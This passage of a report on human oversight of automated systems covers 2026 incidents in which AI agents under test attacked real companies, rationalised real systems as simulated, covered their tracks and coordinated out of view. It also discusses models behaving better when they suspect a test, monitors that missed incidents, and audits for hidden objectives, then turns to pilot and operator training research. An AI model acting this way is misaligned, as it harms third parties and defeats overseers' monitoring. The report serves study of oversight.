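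PyPI's systems, AISI's network alert and the maintainer all responded to what an agent did. None of these responses required knowing the agent's goal, or even that it was an AI. Noticing was enough here, because ending a test harms nobody and leaves no work for a person to take over.

Restarting took far longer than stopping. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, nine weeks after the alert, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed the tests. It published its investigation of the model's behaviour three weeks later. The restart therefore seems to have depended more on better containment than on a settled explanation of why the model had misbehaved.

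### An open connection

Anthropic had to diagnose how the models had reached the internet and why they had then attacked real systems. Answering the first question took days. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

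Meta and Google gave similar explanations. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that a Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Huo's news report *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that the model altered the other company's systems, which would make the incident more serious.

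Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), this also happened during a test by Irregular that apparently had a configuration fault, and the models reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the incident in September, after a newspaper had reported it. The public found out four months after the incident, but Google may have known much earlier.

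The same testing firm was involved in all three incidents, so they may share a cause and should not count as independent signs of how often test environments leak. OpenAI's case was different. One of its agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI later learned its models had been using an internal message board to help one another before the breach.

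### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

An open connection explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it attacked one. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The prompts had said there was no internet access, so the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped without being told to when it recognised a real company.

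By September, Anthropic had changed its view and described two kinds of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, since its only evidence was what the models said they believed.

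In one of several experiments that led to the new diagnosis, Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way. It could evidently recognise the signs, but it explained them away or ignored them while working on the task. Manzey's students did something similar when they opened readings that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway.

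Anthropic also replayed the incident from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, this time giving the model stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was real, or at least hedged, rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, about as often as before, so its statements about its situation were a poor predictor of its actions. It abandoned its original route only when told unmistakably that it had reached the public internet.

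The research model's decision to stop turned out to be weak evidence too. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. Suppose that it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further stretch of ten actions. After 12 stretches, or 120 actions, the probability that it had stopped would be

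1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49

Even on this hopeful assumption, the model would have had about an even chance of continuing for another 120 actions. Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely. The outcome that encouraged the company in July may have been luck.

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task did not name. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the message was the latest input, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. An instruction that works at first may become less effective as the agent continues, so a person who can cut off an agent's access has more reliable control than one who can only give it instructions.

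Anthropic uses "misaligned" more broadly than this report does. It found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide evidence. By this report's narrower definition, they were closer to failing systems than misaligned ones, although their explanations still misled the people diagnosing them. The agent in AISI's test is harder to classify. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but AISI thinks it did all this to complete the task.

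Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results. It has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

### Two investigations of one incident

AISI's incident already has two diagnoses, both published on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that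 nothing is real.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both teams found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been better trained or more aware that they were being evaluated.

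Better training should also improve how a model behaves in ordinary use, while awareness of a test might improve only the test results. Nearly three months after AISI stopped its agents, two groups of specialists had not settled which explanation was right. A company that only uses an agent would find it much harder to tell, since it usually can't replay the model from a chosen moment, inspect its internal workings or look through its training data.

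### Finding an aim that someone has hidden

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested how much such access matters in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the program that scored its answers during training. Four teams who did not know this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine the model itself and its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed to discover it.

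The result suggests that outsiders will struggle to diagnose a model's aims, but it comes from only four teams. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also had important advantages over real investigators. They knew there was something to find, and there was a correct answer because Marks and colleagues had planted it.

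The 2026 investigations had no planted cause and no answer key. Anthropic had at least as much access to Mythos 5 as any of the successful teams had to their model. It examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and still found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced it, but this does not show what caused it.

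Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. The airline pilots who had trained with puzzling instrument readings may have had the same trouble, since practice with familiar faults did not seem to help them with new ones. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests but expects that other gaps remain.

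### Models that suspect a test

People now often use one AI model to monitor another, because agents produce far more text than anyone can read. The monitor may check the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes while planning them, or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, assessed how this and other kinds of oversight were likely to change. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) summarises AISI's own tests of new models, which a technical report describes in full. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

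When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three July incidents, its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But another new set, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was being done, the same mistake Anthropic's staff had made in July.

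A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, so Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

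In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). peralice calls the findings very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison covers a single artificial task.

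If the pattern held more widely, tests that a model recognised as tests could make it look almost five times as well behaved as it was. Its users would then expect few problems, and the experiments on vigilance found that people who expect few problems catch a smaller share of those that occur. Good test results could therefore make an agent's supervisors worse at noticing its misbehaviour, even if their own abilities had not declined.

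In the hacking exercises, suspecting a test seems to have made Mythos 5 behave worse instead of better. It repeatedly treated real systems as simulated and attacked them. A model that believes it is in a test may therefore behave better when the test appears to measure its conduct, and worse when it appears to measure its skill at breaking in. Testers need to measure the effect in each kind of task rather than assume that suspicion always improves behavior, and people who use the model should keep checking what it does.

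## Which capacities can be retrained or handed to machines

Losing an ability matters less if people can quickly get it back, or if a machine can do the job for them. But either remedy has to be in place before the emergency. A pilot with ten minutes to regain control can't go back to the simulator, and a backup machine is useless if it fails along with the system it backs up.

### Who notices when the alarm fails

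Bainbridge thought people were so bad at watching for rare faults that alarms had to do it instead. She then asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working. An alarm is silent both when the plant is healthy and when the alarm is broken, and operators pay little attention to automation that has worked well for a long time. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

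For rare events that operators must notice quickly, Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" if necessary. The extra alarm can be much simpler than the main one, so adding it does more than move the monitoring problem up a level. For example, a timer that sounds when the main alarm stops sending a test signal needs no information about the plant. It would catch an alarm that had lost power, but not one that was running normally and failed to recognise a fault. To catch the second kind of failure, someone has to create a test fault and see whether the alarm sounds.

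Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She argued that computers should not imitate people's gradual decline, which engineers had listed as an advantage over machines, because a slow decline is hard to notice. She suggested that automatic controllers should also watch for unusual movements in what they control. On Flight 006, a system that did this could have sounded a warning while the autopilot was turning the wheel further and further to the left.

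### Monitors that share the system's errors

An AI system that monitors another can read far more than a person can, and it doesn't get bored. But if the two systems were trained on similar data or in similar ways, they may make the same mistakes.

Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of an agent's errors. If a second monitor also misses 5 percent, and its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. Now suppose that 20 percent of the agent's errors come from a weakness that both monitors share, so they always miss those. The share of errors that gets through is then

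one monitor: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24 percent

two monitors: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05² = 20.2 percent

At least 20 percent of the errors will get through however many such monitors an organisation adds. Adding a monitor that uses different evidence would help more. The monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the model's mistake, but the network alert in the UK AISI tests did not depend on what the agents believed.

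Mitchell and colleagues suggest "guardian agents" that would watch how people and agents work together and warn when oversight seems to be weakening. They also suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, and testing whether agents report that they can't complete an impossible task, such as summarising a file that no longer exists. These checks could expose many failing agents, but a misaligned agent might recognise a test and answer honestly only during it.

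### Letting trainees see the aid fail

If people stop checking a machine because it has always worked, trainers can show them that it sometimes fails. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tried this on 24 engineering students, using a version of the simulated space capsule that Manzey later used to compare different aids. They left out one student's results because he did not follow the instructions.

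The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth and handled the other 11 correctly.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in training |
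|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

The warning alone evidently did little. Seeing the aid fail helped a lot, whether in training or on the job, since the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others by the second fault the aid missed. In a real control room, however, the first fault the aid misses could cause the accident that the training was supposed to prevent.

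Seeing missed alarms did not make the students more careful about wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed, not the whole machine. Trainers would therefore have to demonstrate a failure of each important function, and they can't demonstrate failures that nobody has foreseen.

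The experiment also suggests that supervisors could spot people at risk before a failure by recording how much they check the aid. While the aid was still working properly, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis looked at 89 percent of the readings needed to check the aid, compared with 49 percent for those who later followed the wrong diagnosis. However, some of the students who followed it had looked at every relevant reading.

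The students were tested on the day they were trained, so the benefit might fade over months in which the machine works reliably. Such training can also make people too distrustful. People who see a machine make a mistake sometimes ignore it later when it is right, which is known as *algorithm aversion*.

### Planting errors

Organisations can plant errors in a machine's output to keep reminding people that the machine makes mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training.

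Planted errors may also help people catch real ones, because people catch a greater share of failures when failures are common. In the earlier example, an ideal watcher with a sensitivity of 2 catches only one of ten failures in 1,000 checks. If the organisation replaces 90 of the harmless items with planted errors, there are 100 failures in all, and the watcher catches 46 percent of them, which should include four or five of the ten real ones. However, the watcher also raises about 16 false alarms instead of fewer than one, and the organisation has to deal with the planted errors.

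This calculation assumes that the watcher can't tell planted errors from real ones. The score on planted errors also measures how well people do when errors are common, and they would do worse if none were planted. Planted errors could make people distrust the machine, as Bainbridge warned, but less so if the organisation reveals afterwards which ones it planted. Mitchell and colleagues add that measuring reviewers is a form of surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their performance.

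### Emergencies that arrive on schedule

Diagnosing is harder to practise than noticing, because a trainee who knows which fault is coming has nothing to diagnose. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied this problem in 2013 with 18 working 747 pilots. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies in the form used in training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* identifies the emergencies as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and adds that pilots responded more slowly when surprised.

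The pilots clearly knew the right responses, so their training had taught them how to execute those responses. Geven said the training had left out practice at recognising an emergency in its many forms. But the pilots could also have recognised the emergency and responded badly because they were startled.

A stall experiment described by PsyPost (2018) comes closer to isolating surprise. Some pilots met the stall when they expected it. For others it came about five seconds before they reached the expected landmark, just after the researchers had distracted them by asking how sick they felt. The surprised pilots followed the same recovery procedure less well. Some of the difference may have come from the distraction rather than the surprise.

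Less predictable practice seems to help pilots handle failures. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a light twin-propeller aircraft for about half an hour in a Dutch simulator. Instructors told ten of them what would fail and repeated each failure several times. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. In the final test, one engine slowly lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice (*p* = 0.002).

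The two groups flew by hand about equally well and took about the same time to name the failures. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how speed, engine power and control depend on each other, which they needed to know to plan a safe landing. This knowledge is part of diagnosing, which here means understanding a problem well enough to choose a response. But the pilots took the test soon after a very short practice session, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

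### Faults that nobody has practised

The same pilots also faced an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. Varied practice made no significant difference to how quickly they identified it. The experimenters included this test to check that the groups were otherwise alike, and it had too few pilots to rule out a modest benefit. But it provides no evidence that varied practice with some faults makes people better at diagnosing others.

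Bainbridge had foreseen this difficulty. Simple pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognise some faults, but only those that are visible once the readings have settled. Operators need a simulator with changing readings to learn to recognise faults that appear as changes over time. Neither kind of practice is enough for unknown faults, which nobody can simulate. She therefore wanted operators to learn general strategies by using their knowledge of the plant to solve problems. Trainers could also present rare faults without identifying them.

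Written procedures can't cover every situation, so operators have to fill in the gaps. Bainbridge also found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their judgment when the instructions are inadequate.

Some evidence suggests that broader training helps. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment by a researcher named Gillen, in which working US airline crews faced unexpected failures at low and high altitude. Twenty crews flew each scenario. At high altitude, where ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automatic flight system stopped working, success depended most on identifying the problem. Crews with special training did equally well in both scenarios, and Gillen took this as a sign that the training worked for a range of problems. However, the experiment tested only two scenarios, and crews could have done well by staying calm rather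 than by diagnosing the problem better.

### When the suspect helps with the diagnosis

AI can take over much of diagnosis, such as searching logs and comparing possible causes. This may help a great deal when the fault is in equipment such as a pump, but when the fault is in the AI itself, the person also has to investigate the AI's explanation.

Suppose a person working alone finds the right cause 60 percent of the time, and an honest AI assistant finds it 90 percent of the time. Let *q* be the chance that the assistant is misleading them, in which case its diagnosis is always wrong. Following it is better than working alone only if

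0.9 × (1 − *q*) > 0.6, or *q* < 1/3

*q* may usually be tiny, but someone investigating whether the assistant is misaligned already has a reason to think it is higher. If a wrong repair does more harm than no repair, *q* would have to be even lower.

A person can do better than either option by requiring the AI to point to evidence it does not control. If it attributes a failure to a faulty database, the person can check the database's own records. Mitchell and colleagues report that agents have sometimes hidden failures by inventing files or giving unsupported results, so a file supplied by the agent is not good evidence. A different AI system can help with the search, provided that the first could not tamper with the logs and the two don't share a weakness. The auditing exercise with the hidden aim suggested that direct access to the model also matters.

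Checking can use up the time an AI saves. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. She also argues that people can check a computer's decisions only if it makes them in a way and at a speed that people can follow. An AI that met this condition might be much slower than one that simply gave an answer.

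Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's. This stops the AI's answer from shaping theirs and gives them regular practice at diagnosing. Bainbridge noted that operators who only follow advice get no such practice and act more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves. But recording a diagnosis first takes time, so it suits a review of an agent's finished work better than an emergency.

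### Keeping people's hands on the work

Executing is the easiest of the three to practise deliberately, because people can do the work by hand while nothing is wrong. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators may welcome this. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual.

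If hands-on work is too risky or expensive, Bainbridge thought employers must provide a simulator. A very crude one can teach people how a process basically behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Programmers and supply planners need few fast reactions, so a copy of their usual system with the AI switched off may be enough.

Practice by hand can help with noticing too, as Kessel and Wickens found in their cursor experiment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between work with and without AI. They cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures afterwards.

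People also need feedback during practice on whether they are getting the work right. Volz's students had none, which may be why their scores never recovered.

### How fast a lost skill comes back

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, even when they seem to have forgotten most of it. Psychologists measure this with a *savings score*, which Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in the 1880s when he studied his own memory for lists of syllables:

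savings = 1 − (time to relearn ÷ time to learn the first time)

If a job took 40 hours to learn and someone relearns it in 10, the savings are 75 percent. A colleague who never learned it may do just as badly on a test before retraining but will need the full 40 hours. An organisation that plans to retrain people when necessary is therefore assuming they once learned the job properly. That assumption will become less accurate as people who started out with AI replace those who didn't.

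The studies of automated work give little evidence of how large the savings in relearning are. Casner's 747 pilots and Volz's students received no retraining, so nobody knows how quickly it would have removed their errors. Some limited evidence about manual skill comes from the Dutch simulator, where airline pilots needed fewer control movements to land after half an hour of practice. Nearly all of them had flown light twin-engined aircraft before, so they may have been recovering an old skill, or they may just have been getting used to the simulator.

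Even a skill that can be relearned quickly may not come back in time. A programmer whose AI agent has failed can often spend a day relearning a task, but a pilot whose autopilot has failed can't. Savings in relearning shorten the pilot's regular training but don't replace it.

### Which proposals have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures, from enforced breaks to rules that nobody should approve work they will profit from. They recommend combining several, because tired reviewers may not notice that they are tired. Some measures draw on earlier experiments, but others are new, such as tracking whether reviewers stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. They call for research to evaluate the measures and do not report testing the full set together. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

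Medicine has a similar gap between advice and evidence. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position in six statements. The society says doctors should be competent in standard procedures before using AI, understand the basic ideas behind it, practise with approved systems, know about biases such as automation bias, and not rely on AI alone for decisions. It also says clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

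Between 90 and 99 percent of the experts who voted agreed with each statement. But there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, so the curriculum rests on expert opinion. Mori and colleagues could not say whether trainees should start using AI at once or only after learning the basics, and a clinic would need to know this to prevent never-skilling. They also write that no study had tested training in how to interact with AI, in endoscopy "and beyond". That is overstated if it includes other automated aids, because the Berlin experiments tested such training.

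Monitoring detection rates is sensible, but it won't reveal a loss of skill if the AI is always on. Mori and colleagues mention that clinics might need a period without AI to see how it has affected doctors. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the size reported in Poland, a clinic would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before introducing it and another 820 afterward. A group of clinics could manage that, but checking each doctor separately would take far too long. Showing doctors recorded examinations with known polyps would be quicker, but it would test only how well they spot polyps, not how well they handle the camera.

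The evidence for retraining comes mostly from short experiments with students or small groups of pilots. It supports some of the practice in the table below, but nobody has shown that a programme covering noticing, diagnosing and executing improves real takeovers.

| | Test that exposes the loss | Practice that restores it | Machine substitute | The substitute's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Plant errors in the work and in the automation, without an alarm | Training in which each function of the machine sometimes fails | Alarms and independent monitors | They can fail silently, miss unforeseen problems or share the system's errors |
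| Diagnosing | Announce an unfamiliar fault and ask for an explanation, without AI help | Varied faults that trainees don't know in advance | AI that searches logs and suggests causes | It may be wrong or misleading, and people who follow it get no practice |
| Executing | Have people do the work by hand, at a realistic pace and volume | Regular hands-on work or simulator sessions, with feedback | Automatic shutdown or a backup controller | It covers only the failures its designers planned for, and a misaligned system might block it |
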